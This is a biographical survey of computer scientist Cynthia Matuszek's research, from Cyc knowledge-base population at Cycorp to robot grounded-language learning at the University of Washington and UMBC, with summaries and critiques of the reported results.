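# Cynthia Matuszek: a career from Cycorp to the University of Washington and the UMBC robotics lab

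## Career in outline and the common-sense work at Cycorp

Cynthia Matuszek is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), who studies how robots can learn the meaning of human language from people and from their surroundings. Before turning to robots, she worked at Cycorp, the company in Austin, Texas, that develops Cyc, a decades-long project to write down what everybody knows in formal logic.

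Matuszek earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin. After Cycorp, she earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle, where Dieter Fox and Luke Zettlemoyer co-supervised her thesis on grounded language (language whose words refer to things a robot can perceive or do in the physical world). She finished the doctorate in 2014, joined UMBC that autumn, founded the Interactive Robotics and Language lab there, and is now a tenured associate professor. UMBC's department entry, *Cynthia Matuszek*, dates her bachelor's degree to 2000 and her master's to 2010, while the university's faculty profile, *Dr. Cynthia Matuszek*, gives 1999 and 2009.

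Matuszek's dates at Cycorp are less clear than the rest of her career. A UMBC news item from March 2022, *Prof. Cynthia Matuszek receives prestigious NSF CAREER award*, gives her position there as senior research lead but no dates. Cycorp's *Publications* lists ten papers that she co-wrote, five from 2005, three from 2006 and two from 2007, and the two from 2007 still give Cycorp as her affiliation. Each paper has between four and twelve authors. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, is on several of them, as are Michael Witbrock, John Cabral, Robert Kahlert and Purvesh Shah. Matuszek is first author of two, but that is little evidence of who did what, so the results should be credited to the teams.

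### What Cyc was for

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence's main success was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules to one narrow job. MYCIN helped to diagnose blood infections, and DENDRAL did chemical analysis. Outside their narrow jobs, such programs failed in ways no person would. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, repeat an example from Lenat's earlier writing, in which someone describes a 1969 Chevrolet to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. In answer to its questions, the user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program concludes that the patient has measles. In a second example, a program approves a car loan for an applicant who reports being 18 and having spent twenty years in the same job.

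These programs may have had good rules about skin and credit, but they lacked the facts that inanimate objects don't get diseases and that nobody starts a job two years before being born. Such facts are common-sense knowledge, which people assume everyone has and seldom state. Lenat's remedy was to build a very large knowledge base, a store of facts and rules written in a formal language that software can reason over, and to let other programs draw on it. He began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, and founded Cycorp at the end of 1994, according to the podcast Voices in AI.

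The team wanted to record the knowledge that writers leave out because readers can supply it, rather than the facts found in an encyclopedia. Panton and colleagues call this knowledge the "white space" of a text. For example, historians write that someone assassinated President Lincoln, but they don't add that he was no longer president two months later, that he was not alive 300 years earlier, or that nobody can assassinate a chair.

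Cycorp wrote all this by hand because Lenat had come to believe that there was no "free lunch". Many researchers at the time hoped that programs would pick up knowledge from text, and he had worked on such methods in the 1970s. But a program needs common sense to read. In "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", "they" means the police; change "feared" to "advocated" and it means the protestors, though the grammar is the same. Even a program that could read would not find what it needed, because textbooks and almanacs leave out obvious facts, such as that the dead stay dead. People would therefore have to enter a broad foundation first. Machine learning could take over later, on the theory that a system, like a person, learns at the edges of what it already knows.

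Lenat's team planned a series of efforts, each lasting ten years and taking between two and ten person-centuries: first the knowledge base, then language understanding, then automated discovery. In 2006, *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, put the work so far at twenty years and about 900 person-years. That is twice the time planned for one stage and close to the upper estimate of its labour, although some of the work had gone into language processing and tools. The paper reports a knowledge base of 2.2 million assertions (facts and rules) about 250,000 terms. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, dates that count to mid-2004, and other Cycorp papers give 3.2 million assertions in 2005 and 4.6 million in 2007.

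### How CycL rules out nonsense

The knowledge base is written in CycL, a formal language that extends first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A CycL sentence begins with a predicate, which names a relation, followed by the things it relates. Two basic predicates are `isa`, which places a thing in a collection, and `genls`, which places one collection inside another. Given that Fido is a dog and that all dogs are mammals, Cyc's inference engine can conclude that Fido is a mammal.

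Predicates have assertions about them too, and these are what keep nonsense out. The predicate `biologicalMother` relates an animal to the female animal that gave birth to it, and Matuszek and colleagues print three assertions that define its proper use:

- `(isa biologicalMother IrreflexiveBinaryPredicate)`
- `(arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal)`
- `(arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal)`

The first means that nothing can be its own mother. The other two are argument constraints, which require an animal in the first place after the predicate and a female animal in the second. The paper's example of a grammatical sentence that could not be true in any context is "Julia gave birth to a prime number". In CycL, the prime number would have to go in the first place, as the offspring. A number is not an animal, so the sentence is ill-formed, and Cyc can reject it without investigating Julia.

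A specific rule could do the same job, but then someone would have to write another rule about giving birth to chairs, and another about giving birth to Tuesdays. The constraint on the predicate covers all of these at once. Constraints on collections work in a similar way. Witbrock and colleagues use the claim that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture, which Cyc would block because of an assertion that animals and manufactured products have no members in common. (A footnote concedes that this may not be eternally true.)

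Most common-sense knowledge is less strict than this. Dogs have four legs, for example, but some have three. CycL therefore has five truth values instead of two, and many assertions are true only by default, so new knowledge can override them. When lines of reasoning conflict, the inference engine weighs the arguments for and against. Two contradictory statements can also both be right in their own settings, such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires". Cyc handles this with microtheories, separate contexts that must be internally consistent but may contradict one another.

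To try the language on a new subject, Matuszek and colleagues wrote part of a description of Martin Luther burning a papal document in Wittenberg in 1520. Most of the vocabulary already existed, including terms for Luther and for a social gathering. The description had to distinguish the copy that was burned from the document as a written work, or Cyc would have inferred that Luther had destroyed the work itself. Burning one copy of *Moby Dick*, for example, does not destroy the novel. The paper became a reference for the notation. *Graph-Based Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning for Improving Q/A Performance* (2010) cites it for Cyc's conventions, and in *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016), Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey assume that readers know the language from it and two other works.

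### Filling Cyc from the web

By 2005 the Cycorp team thought the knowledge base was broad enough to test whether it could help extend itself, which was the second half of Lenat's plan. In *Searching for Common Sense*, Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues described a six-step method, with one example about religion in Iran.

1. **Choose a question.** The program takes a predicate, fills one place and leaves the other blank: `(hasBeliefSystems Iran ?X)`, or roughly, what does Iran believe in?
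2. **Search.** Hand-written templates turn the question into fragments of English such as "Iran adheres to", which the program submits to Google.
3. **Extract a candidate.** On each page that contains the fragment, the program looks in the rest of the sentence for a phrase that satisfies the argument constraint. "Islam" does, and the program writes the candidate fact in CycL.
4. **Check it against the knowledge base.** The inference engine tries to prove the candidate true or false. A provable candidate adds nothing new, and a disprovable one is wrong. Cyc could rule out Auguste Rodin as a founder of Palestine Islamic Jihad, for instance, because Rodin died 72 years before the group began.
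5. **Check it against the web.** The program puts the candidate back into English in several wordings and searches again. Pages containing "Iran believes in Islam" turned up, and one match is enough. A candidate with no match goes no further.
6. **Pass it to a person.** A reviewer reads the surviving sentences in English, and the correct ones enter the knowledge base.

The test used 233 templates and 134 two-place predicates, which the team had picked by trial and error because they produced useful searches. For each predicate, the program ran queries on up to 20 things of the right type, choosing those that appeared in the most assertions. The team had assumed these would be the most interesting. For people, they tended to be Cycorp's own ontologists (the specialists who write CycL), who ranked above any head of state.

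The run used 348 questions and about 4,290 searches, more than Google allowed in a day, and produced 1,016 candidate facts. Cyc already held 384 of them. The inference engine disproved only four, including the claim that Iran lies north of Iran. The second web search eliminated 566. A human reviewer judged 32 of the remaining 61 new candidates true and 29 false. The reviewer also checked 53 of the candidates without a match on the web and judged eight true.

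The web check was of some use, since about half of the facts it accepted were true, against 15% of a sample of those it rejected. But the paper's summary overstates the result. Its total of 77 "novel, correct facts" includes 45 false ones that the program rightly rejected, along with the 32 true ones it accepted. Matuszek and colleagues also conclude that the check recognised 80% of the new true facts, because it accepted 32 of the 40 that the reviewer found. But those 40 came from all of the accepted facts and only a sample of the rejected ones. If the sample was typical, the check wrongly rejected some 85 true facts among the 566, and recognised closer to a quarter of the true facts.

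Matuszek and colleagues argue that losing true facts may not matter much because the web is so large. Accepting false statements is a bigger problem. For example, the program accepted a wrong founding date for the Jewish Defense League because some page contained matching words. The team acknowledged that human review would be necessary until this improved. The method did cut the number of sentences for review from 1,016 to 61, and the reviewer no longer needed to know CycL.

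The next year, Matuszek worked with Shah, Schneider and other colleagues on a narrower follow-up, *Automated Population of Cyc*. Their program looked for nine kinds of fact about 413 terrorist groups. Cyc already held a good deal of information on this subject, which made the answers easier to check. Besides searching with templates, the program could now use descriptions of a group in running text, or search for each answer in a list of possibilities. It found 1,045 candidate facts, 28% of the number the team sought, and at least one fact for 162 of the groups.

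| Kind of fact | Candidates | Web check confirmed | Reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 459 | 180 | 102 |
| Location | 225 | 39 | 4 |
| Founder | 133 | 45 | 16 |
| Members | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Residence | 76 | 25 | 9 |
| Region of operation | 32 | 13 | 11 |
| Possessions | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Military wing | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Political wing | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| **All** | **1,045** | **324** | **156** |

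The overall acceptance rate of 48% is close to the previous year's 52%, but the two figures measure different things. In 2006 the reviewers judged whether a candidate fact was a reasonable reading of its source web page, not whether it was true, because the truth about many of these groups was hard to establish.

Many of the errors had simple causes. Five groups had very common or shared names (there is a National Liberation Army in Bolivia and another in Colombia), which accounted for 51 wrong facts, or 16% of all the facts the web check had confirmed. The poor results for location came partly from an oversight. The program searched for where each group was located, but also for what was located *in* it, so a page about a suburb "located in Ku Klux Klan country" produced an answer. Shah and colleagues proposed letting the program add facts by itself only where precision was high and keeping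 people involved for the rest. The table supports that caution, though the perfect scores at the bottom are based on a total of ten facts.

In 2007 Matthew Taylor of the University of Texas, Matuszek and colleagues published two papers that applied machine learning to other tasks in Cyc. *Autonomous Classification of Knowledge into an Ontology* describes a program trained to file each new assertion in the right microtheory. The program reached 98% precision and recall on a small and fairly tidy part of the knowledge base. *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that learned by trial and error which reasoning step to take next. It beat Cycorp's hand-tuned module on a score based mainly on the number of steps, but not on computing time.

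### The case against hand-coding

Some of the criticism concerned OpenCyc, the part of Cyc that Cycorp released for free, with 47,000 terms and 306,000 assertions. Critics complained that most of its many predicates had few facts attached, and that the rules that would spell out their meaning were missing. In 2006, Matuszek and colleagues agreed that this criticism had merit but replied that it overlooked the knowledge in the definitions themselves. For example, the argument constraints on `biologicalMother` already encode a piece of common sense, and do so more concisely than a set of separate rules would.

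The reply is correct but incomplete, because a constraint only limits what can be said. The rule that a mother must be a female animal lets a program reject the prime number, but the program can't use it to work out who anybody's mother is, or that mothers usually look after their young. OpenCyc was therefore useful for checking and sharing data, but people who wanted it to draw conclusions about the world had reason to complain.

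The wider objection was that writing knowledge by hand takes too long. Coursey (2006), in *An Approach Towards Self-Supervised Classification Using Cyc*, a master's thesis at the University of North Texas, began from this objection and used Cyc to help classify Wikipedia articles automatically. Cycorp did not really dispute it. Witbrock and colleagues wrote in 2005 that Cyc would need substantially more than its two million assertions to reach comprehensive common sense, and that the company had to find less laborious ways of getting them. Cycorp argued that the hand-written core would be worth the effort because software could use it to generate sensible questions, suggest answers and catch mistakes, so that people with little or no training could enter new knowledge.

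There was some evidence of this for simple facts. Lightly trained people entered details of terrorist attacks at an average of 96 assertions an hour, using forms that Cyc generated from its own knowledge. Another tool compared web pages with the knowledge base to suggest general statements, such as which products a café sells. Reviewers approved about 400 of its suggestions an hour. These statements were much closer to common sense than facts such as founding dates.

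Human experts wrote about three rules an hour. When the team had a program propose rules from existing facts, a reviewer could check twenty an hour, of which 7.5% were correct and another 35% needed only minor editing. That comes to one or two usable rules an hour, and perhaps seven more after editing, which is faster than writing rules by hand if the edits are quick. Witbrock and colleagues doubted that amateur volunteers would ever do this kind of review well.

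The web searches mostly collected facts about particular people, places and groups. Matuszek and colleagues considered this a strength, since experts should not have to spend their time on such facts. But Lenat had started writing knowledge by hand because text leaves common sense unstated, and the 2005 and 2006 experiments did not show a program finding it there. The 2005 paper acknowledges that Cyc's original promise, a basis of knowledge that would let software learn from language as people do, "has not yet been fulfilled".

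## Grounded language: the doctoral work at the University of Washington

At the University of Washington, Matuszek worked on connecting words to what a robot can see or do, a connection that was missing from Cyc's logic. Grounding a word means connecting it to an action or to a percept, which is the information a robot's sensors provide about an object or scene.

A Cyc entry for "yellow" connects the term only to other terms. For example, the entry might list yellow as a colour, so a program could conclude that a yellow block has a colour. But to find the yellow block with a camera, a robot also needs a classifier for "yellow", a procedure that takes the part of the image showing an object and returns the probability that the object is yellow.

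In her thesis, *Talking to Robots: Learning to Ground Human Language in Perception and Execution* (2014), Matuszek argued that robots should learn from examples how words connect to what they perceive and do. She also argued that a robot can use its surroundings to narrow down what a sentence can mean, and use the sentence to help make sense of a noisy scene. The project drew on the fields of both her advisers. Dieter Fox had worked on robot mapping and vision, and Luke Zettlemoyer on semantic parsers, programs that turn a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning.

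### Following directions

The first test problem was finding the way through a building. In *Following Directions Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2010), Matuszek, Fox and Koscher treated English directions as text to translate into a small formal language for paths. In that language, a path is a series of rooms and halls connected by junctions, and `(j4 rt)` means a right turn at a four-way junction. The program learned from paired examples that "turn right" tends to go with `rt`, much as translation software learns that "je" goes with "I".

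The formal language required details that people leave out. Someone who says "turn right" doesn't mention whether the junction has three exits or four, or whether a room or a hall lies on each side of it. So a single right turn could be written in 12 ways, and each further instruction multiplied the possibilities. The team kept the search manageable by considering only paths that existed on the robot's map, which software had built and labelled from laser measurements. A simulated robot tried the most probable path first. If it didn't reach the destination, it went back and tried the next one.

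For training, eight volunteers gave 33 sets of directions for five paths through the university's computer science building. The team cut these into phrases and recombined them to make a much larger set of artificial examples. For the test, four other volunteers gave 20 sets of directions for five paths through an Intel research lab. People could follow only 14 of them. The program followed ten of those 14 and none of the other six.

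Matuszek and colleagues report a success rate of about 70%, but that counts only the directions people could follow. The program followed half of all 20 sets. The test was also easier than ordinary use because the team had asked the new volunteers to give directions in roughly the same style as the training group.

A more basic limitation was that the path language described only the places a robot passed through, so it could not express "go to the end of the hall", which depends on what comes after the last step. The program also needed a complete map in advance.

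Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System* (2012), addressed both problems by translating each instruction into a short computer program instead of a path. They called the programming language Robot Control Language. "Go to the second junction and go left" becomes:

`(do-sequentially (do-n-times 2 (do-until (junction current-loc) (move-to forward-loc))) (turn-left))`

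The robot moves forward until it reaches a junction, does this twice, and turns left. The same program works in any building, so the robot can run it while exploring somewhere new. The parser had also learned that "go" means moving forward in "go to" but turning in "go left".

Experts had to write the correct program for every training sentence. The data were 418 instructions, some from the 2010 study and some from twelve new people who described harder routes. The team first checked how often the parser exactly reproduced an expert's program for sentences it had not seen. Its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 71%, and its recall (the share of all right answers it found) was 73%.

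In the main test, a simulated robot in an unfamiliar building had to follow instructions from people whose sentences were not in the training data. A run counted as a success only if the robot took the intended route. The robot succeeded on 66.3% of single-sentence instructions and 48.9% of longer instructions, which averaged five sentences.

The result for long routes is better than the result for short routes would suggest. If each sentence had an independent two-in-three chance of success, a robot would complete only about one in eight five-sentence routes. The failures were therefore probably concentrated in certain sentences or speakers. Matuszek and colleagues suspected that the parser had trouble with how individual people gave directions, and proposed collecting examples from more people.

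### Learning words and classifiers together

Both programs relied on concepts that experts had defined in advance. Robot Control Language had to contain the term `junction` before a parser could learn the English for it. *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning* (Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2012) presented a program that could add new concepts by itself, by learning from people's descriptions of objects as someone pointed at them. The work combined Zettlemoyer's earlier research on parsing with Liefeng Bo's on extracting useful features from images. In her thesis, Matuszek says the work would not have been possible without Nicholas FitzGerald.

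The program receives a sentence, x, and a set of objects on a table, O, which it separates from the background using a camera that records colour and depth. It has to choose G, the group of objects that the speaker means. It can't be sure what the sentence means or what properties the objects have, so the model has a variable for each. The logical form z is one possible meaning of the sentence. The "possible world" w is one possible set of yes-or-no answers about every object, such as whether it is yellow and whether it is a cube. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to the same choice:

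P(G | x, O) = Σ_z Σ_w P(z | x) × P(w | O) × P(G | z, w)

- **P(z | x)** is the probability that the sentence has meaning z. It comes from the semantic parser.
- **P(w | O)** is the probability that the objects have the properties in w. It comes from the visual classifiers, one for each colour or shape. The model treats their answers as independent and multiplies the probabilities together.
- **P(G | z, w)** is 1 if meaning z picks out exactly the objects in G when w is true, and 0 if it doesn't.

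Suppose someone says "the yellow block" in front of three objects. The parser considers two meanings. With probability 0.8, "block" means a cube, and the logical form is `λx.color(x, yellow) ∧ shape(x, cube)`, the set of things that are both yellow and cubes. With probability 0.2, "block" adds nothing, like "thing", and the form is `λx.color(x, yellow)`. The classifiers give the following probabilities (all the numbers in this example are invented):

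| Object | Yellow | Cube | Yellow and a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yellow cube | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B: yellow cylinder | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| C: red cube | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

If "block" means a cube, the probability that A fits and the others don't is 0.72 × 0.73 × 0.91, or about 0.48. If "block" adds nothing, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.08. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two meanings gives 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.29 for A and B together, and less for every other group, so the program chooses A.

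Training uses the same calculation in reverse. If a teacher says "the yellow block" and indicates only A, the probability that "block" means a cube rises from 0.8 to 0.96. The program adjusts the parser slightly in that direction and adjusts the cube classifier to score A higher and B lower. If the teacher indicates both A and B instead, the probability that "block" means a cube falls to 0.49. The teacher never has to explain what "block" means or label any object as a cube.

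A new word may name a new property, be another word for a known one, or add no meaning. The program therefore creates several blank classifiers and pairs the word with each of them, as well as with existing meanings. Over many examples, the pairings that lead to the right objects gain weight. In one run, "red", "green" and "blue" each became strongly associated with a different new classifier, while "thing" and "toys" came to have no meaning.

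### How well the joint model worked

The team filmed 142 scenes in which a person gestured at some of the toys on a table, including wooden blocks, plastic food and building bricks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, described the objects in writing. This produced 1,003 sentences covering six colours and six shapes.

For six of the twelve properties, the team gave the program the logical form of each sentence and the correct answers for the classifiers. The program then had to learn the other six from only the sentences, the images and the objects indicated. The team tested it on new scenes and compared it with two simpler programs using F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

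| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| New classifiers with a hand-made thesaurus | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Original parser, with no new classifiers | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The comparison with the original parser is not very informative, because that program could not learn the new words and skipped them. The thesaurus version was a stronger baseline. People had given it about five synonyms for each colour or shape, which the joint model did not have. When the thesaurus version chose an object, it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the objects it should have chosen. This may be partly because it had less to learn from, since it could use a scene to train a classifier only if the description contained words from a single list of synonyms.

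The program learned colours much more easily than shapes. In a sample run, the new colour classifiers were 97% accurate and the new shape classifiers 74%, with cubes and cylinders sometimes hard to tell apart. The program also needed a fair amount of expert help at the start. It no longer learned new words well when the team gave it fewer than about 150 fully labelled sentences.

Matuszek and colleagues believed this was the first method to learn visual classifiers and a semantic parser together. According to Matuszek's thesis, Krishnamurthy and Kollar adapted the model in 2013 so that a program could answer queries about what its classifiers had detected.

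### Adding gestures

People had written or typed all the language in these studies, and the joint model took it as given which objects the teacher was indicating. Someone standing next to a robot is more likely to talk and point. Matuszek, Bo and colleagues, in *Learning from Unscripted Deictic Gesture and Language for Human-Robot Interactions* (2014), studied how people do this when nobody tells them which gestures to use. (Deictic gestures are those that direct attention to something, such as pointing.)

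Thirteen participants each described 28 scenes, which produced 364 videos. An experimenter held up a tablet with certain objects circled, and the participant had to indicate those objects as if to a robot. Some people pointed with several fingers or both hands, others drew circles in the air or swept an open hand over a group of blocks, and some used only words.

The team trained a classifier on how the distance and direction from the hand to each object changed throughout the video. Simply picking the object closest to the hand works poorly, because people often move their hands over objects they don't mean. When the team set the classifier to find 80% of the objects that people had indicated, 91% of its choices were correct, compared with 63% for a classifier that used only how close the hand came to each object.

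The language part was simpler than in 2012, with no grammar, and learned only which words tended to go with which colours and shapes. The program added its score to the gesture score, so that people could use either or both. On videos held back for testing, the combination did better than language or gesture alone, with a best F1 of 81%. At the best setting, it identified every object in a scene correctly 58% of the time. People managed 87% whether they read only the transcripts or also watched the silent videos, so gesture added almost nothing for them.

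The team then tried the program on Gambit, a real robot arm, with five new participants who told it which objects to put in a bin. Gambit could also play chess with ordinary boards and pieces. *Gambit* (2011), by Matuszek, Mayton and colleagues, reports that the arm beat all three of its robot opponents at a 2010 competition.

| Input to the robot | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
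| Gesture | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Compared with language alone, adding gesture helped the robot find more of the right objects, but it also selected a few more wrong ones. The combination had the same F1 as gesture alone, and Matuszek and colleagues did not consider it a clear improvement. They blamed the language component, which was trained on handmade transcripts but had to rely on speech recognition when the robot used it. Speech recognition caused 46% of the errors in interpreting language. The trial, with five people and 22 objects, was too small to show whether the combination was better than gesture alone.

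### Limits of the early results

All the object studies used a few toys spaced apart on a table. The 2012 program dealt with twelve properties and the 2014 one with four colours and six named shapes. The 2012 grammar could only join properties with "and", so it could not represent "the block next to the cup" or "the one that isn't red". The robots that followed directions were only simulated, and their maps contained no furniture or other landmarks. The results show that a program can learn the meanings of words from examples like these, but they are little evidence of how well the methods would work in a real kitchen.

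Many robots now rely instead on large neural networks pretrained on images and text from the web, which have already learned to connect words such as "yellow" with what a camera sees. Some use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into the robot's movements.

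## The UMBC lab: learning language from everyday speakers

At UMBC, Matuszek wanted robots to learn from the people who would use them, not from experts. Her Interactive Robotics and Language (IRAL) lab describes its goal as "developing robots that everyday people can talk to", to assign a task or tell the robot about its surroundings.

Her main collaborators there have been Francis Ferraro, who works on language processing; Edward Raff, who is also at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton; and Don Engel, who worked with her on virtual reality. Students including Nisha Pillai, Luke Richards, Gaoussou Youssouf Kebe and Padraig Higgins led much of the research.

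One early aim was to drop the Washington work's assumption that every new word named a colour or a shape. A robot in a kitchen will hear words such as "banana" that name neither. Pillai, Matuszek and Ferraro (2021), in *Neural Variational Learning for Grounded Language Acquisition*, trained a neural network to compress 703 measurements of an object's colour and form into 50 numbers. The program then used those numbers to learn a classifier for each word, without being told what kind of word it was.

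On a set of 72 objects and 22 words, the average F1 score was 0.713, compared with 0.706 for an older method that trained separate colour, shape and object classifiers for each word. The bigger gain was on the hardest word, where F1 rose from 0.246 to 0.456. With compression to 12 or 100 numbers instead of 50, the average fell below the older method's.

### One space for words and images

The lab's central method does not use separate classifiers. In *Practical Cross-modal Manifold Alignment for Robotic Grounded Language Learning* (2021), Nguyen, Richards and colleagues started with two existing neural networks. One turns a sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the other turns a colour and depth image into a list of 4,096. The two lists are unrelated because different teams trained the networks on different material.

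Nguyen and colleagues added two smaller networks, one for each list, that each produce 1,024 numbers. Each set of numbers marks a point in a shared space, and training moves the points until a description of a mug lies near images of mugs and far from images of bananas. A robot can find what a speaker means by looking for the images closest to the sentence. The original networks stay unchanged, so a robot that already uses them for other jobs needs only 36% more parameters.

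Training works on three examples at a time and tries to reduce a quantity called the triplet loss:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

- **a** is the anchor, an image or a description, such as a picture of a mug.
- **p** is the positive, another example from the same class, such as "a white cup with a handle".
- **n** is the negative, an example from a different class, such as "a ripe banana".
- **d** is the distance between two points in the shared space. Nguyen and colleagues used cosine distance, which is 0 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.
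- **m** is the margin, the amount by which the negative must be farther away than the positive. Here it was 0.4.

Suppose the picture of the mug starts at a distance of 0.5 from the cup description and 0.6 from the banana description (invented numbers). The right description is closer, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.3. The program adjusts both small networks to move the picture closer to the cup description and farther from the banana description. If the distances become 0.2 and 0.7, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is 0 and this triplet causes no further change.

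The negative examples are essential because a program that only pulls matching pairs together can succeed by putting everything in the same place. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version without negatives, and it did badly on every measure.

The test data were 7,455 pairs of images and typed descriptions in 51 classes, such as tomatoes, pears and water bottles. The program was tested on new objects from classes it had been trained on. The strongest competing method was Deep CCA, which transforms two sets of data to make them correlate. Some versions ended with Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit the other.

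| Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Reciprocal rank | Nearest neighbours | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss with Procrustes | 0.983 | 0.725 | 0.802 | 0.787 | 0.686 |
| Triplet loss alone | 0.978 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.692 |
| Deep CCA with Procrustes | 0.855 | 0.716 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.359 |
| No negatives, no Procrustes | 0.542 | 0.337 | 0.208 | 0.181 | 0.031 |

The two F1 scores measure how well a program decides which images fit a description. The micro score is less impressive than it looks because it appears to be the share of all yes-or-no decisions that were right. A description fits only 2 or 3% of the images, so a program that rejected every image would score about 0.97. The macro score gives yes and no answers equal weight. On that score, the triplet method beat the lab's previous result of 0.689, but Deep CCA scored nearly as high as the triplet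 method.

Nguyen and colleagues report in their abstract that their triplet method outperformed its rivals on all five measures, but their table shows Deep CCA ahead on two, reciprocal rank and the nearest-neighbour score. Reciprocal rank depends on how far down the list of closest items the first correct match comes. The nearest-neighbour score is the accuracy of classifying an item by its five closest neighbours, and they chose it to represent what a robot would have to do in practice. They reasonably preferred the triplet method because it also preserved distances, so two objects whose descriptions are far apart tend to have images that are far apart.

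The method normally needs someone to label the class of each object, which the owner of a household robot is unlikely to do. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried a version without labels. They used each image's own description as the positive example and drew the negative example from the quarter of descriptions least similar to it. Macro F1 fell only slightly, from 0.725 to 0.698.

### From typing to speech

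People will mostly talk to household robots, but researchers usually train these robots on typed text. The common solution is to transcribe what people say with a speech recogniser and treat the transcript as typed text. This approach had caused problems in Matuszek's 2014 trial with the Gambit arm. A recogniser also discards tone of voice, can't use the robot's camera to work out unclear words, and makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than others.

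To study the problem, the lab needed recordings of people describing things in their own words, but many existing collections consisted of people or computers reading written captions aloud. In 2021, Kebe, Higgins and colleagues released their own collection in *A Spoken Language Dataset of Descriptions for Speech-Based Grounded Language Learning*. They placed 207 household objects from 47 classes on a turntable in front of a colour and depth camera. The objects included food, tools, office supplies, and medicine bottles, bandages and other things a robot might fetch for an older or injured person.

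Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at four views of an object and described it. The dataset has 16,500 spoken descriptions from 552 people and 16,500 typed ones. The spoken descriptions were slightly longer, averaging 11.7 words against 10.5, and contained more filler. "Like" appeared 889 times in the speech but was not among the common words in the typed text.

Google's speech recogniser transcribed all the recordings. The team checked 250 of the transcripts by hand and rated 80% good or perfect and 11% unusable. Team members also listened to samples from each speaker and noted apparent gender, accent, voice quality and background noise, so that researchers could check whether a system worked better for some people than others. They heard an accent other than mainstream American in 279 of the 552 speakers.

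In *Bridging the Gap*, a paper for the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Kebe, Richards and colleagues (2021) used this dataset to test whether a robot could do without transcripts. They compared several ways of turning sound into numbers and aligned each with the images by triplet loss. The best was wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns patterns in speech from large numbers of recordings. Since wav2vec 2.0 can also produce transcripts, the team could compare using speech directly with using transcripts from the same model. The table also includes the dataset paper's results for Google's transcripts and typed text.

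| Input | Rank score, 3 objects | Rank score, 5 objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Transcripts, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Transcripts, Google | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Typed descriptions | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Random choice | 0.61 | 0.46 | – |

The rank score is an average over all the tests, where each test counts as 1 if the program's first choice is the right object, 1/2 if its second choice is, and so on. The test with three objects is harder because one of the wrong objects belongs to the same class as the right one. A program that could always tell an apple from an orange but had to guess between two apples would score 0.75. A score of 0.85 means that the program could often tell the two apples apart as well.

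Raw speech did better than transcripts from wav2vec 2.0, and Kebe and colleagues concluded that transcription loses useful information. But Google's transcripts did better than raw speech on all three measures, and by a wide margin on two, so skipping transcription helped only when the alternative was the weaker recogniser.

According to the dataset paper, the alignment method also did not work well on classes of object that were missing from the training data. This limit matters for a robot in somebody's home.

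### Did raw speech help people with accents?

*Bridging the Gap* also reports two tests of whether the choice between transcripts and raw speech affects some speakers more than others. In the first, the team trained a separate model for each of 87 people who had described enough objects, using about 41 examples per person. About half of these speakers had an accent. With transcripts, models for accented speakers scored about 6% lower than models for the others. With raw speech, the difference was about 2%.

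This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that learning from raw speech could make robots fairer. However, each model had only about 21 test examples, and with only 87 speakers, accent may be correlated with other differences, such as microphone quality.

In the second test, the team pooled speakers into groups and gave each pair of groups the same amount of data. The scores are for the task with five objects.

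| Group | Examples | Transcripts | Raw speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accent | 8,191 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accent | 8,191 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Men | 7,897 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Women | 7,897 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Low background noise | 1,352 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| High background noise | 1,352 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Low volume | 350 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| High volume | 350 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

In this test, accented speakers scored about ten points higher than the others with either kind of input, so raw speech made little difference to the gap. Kebe and colleagues suggest that individual differences matter less once many speakers are pooled. That might explain why the accented speakers' earlier disadvantage disappeared, but not why it reversed.

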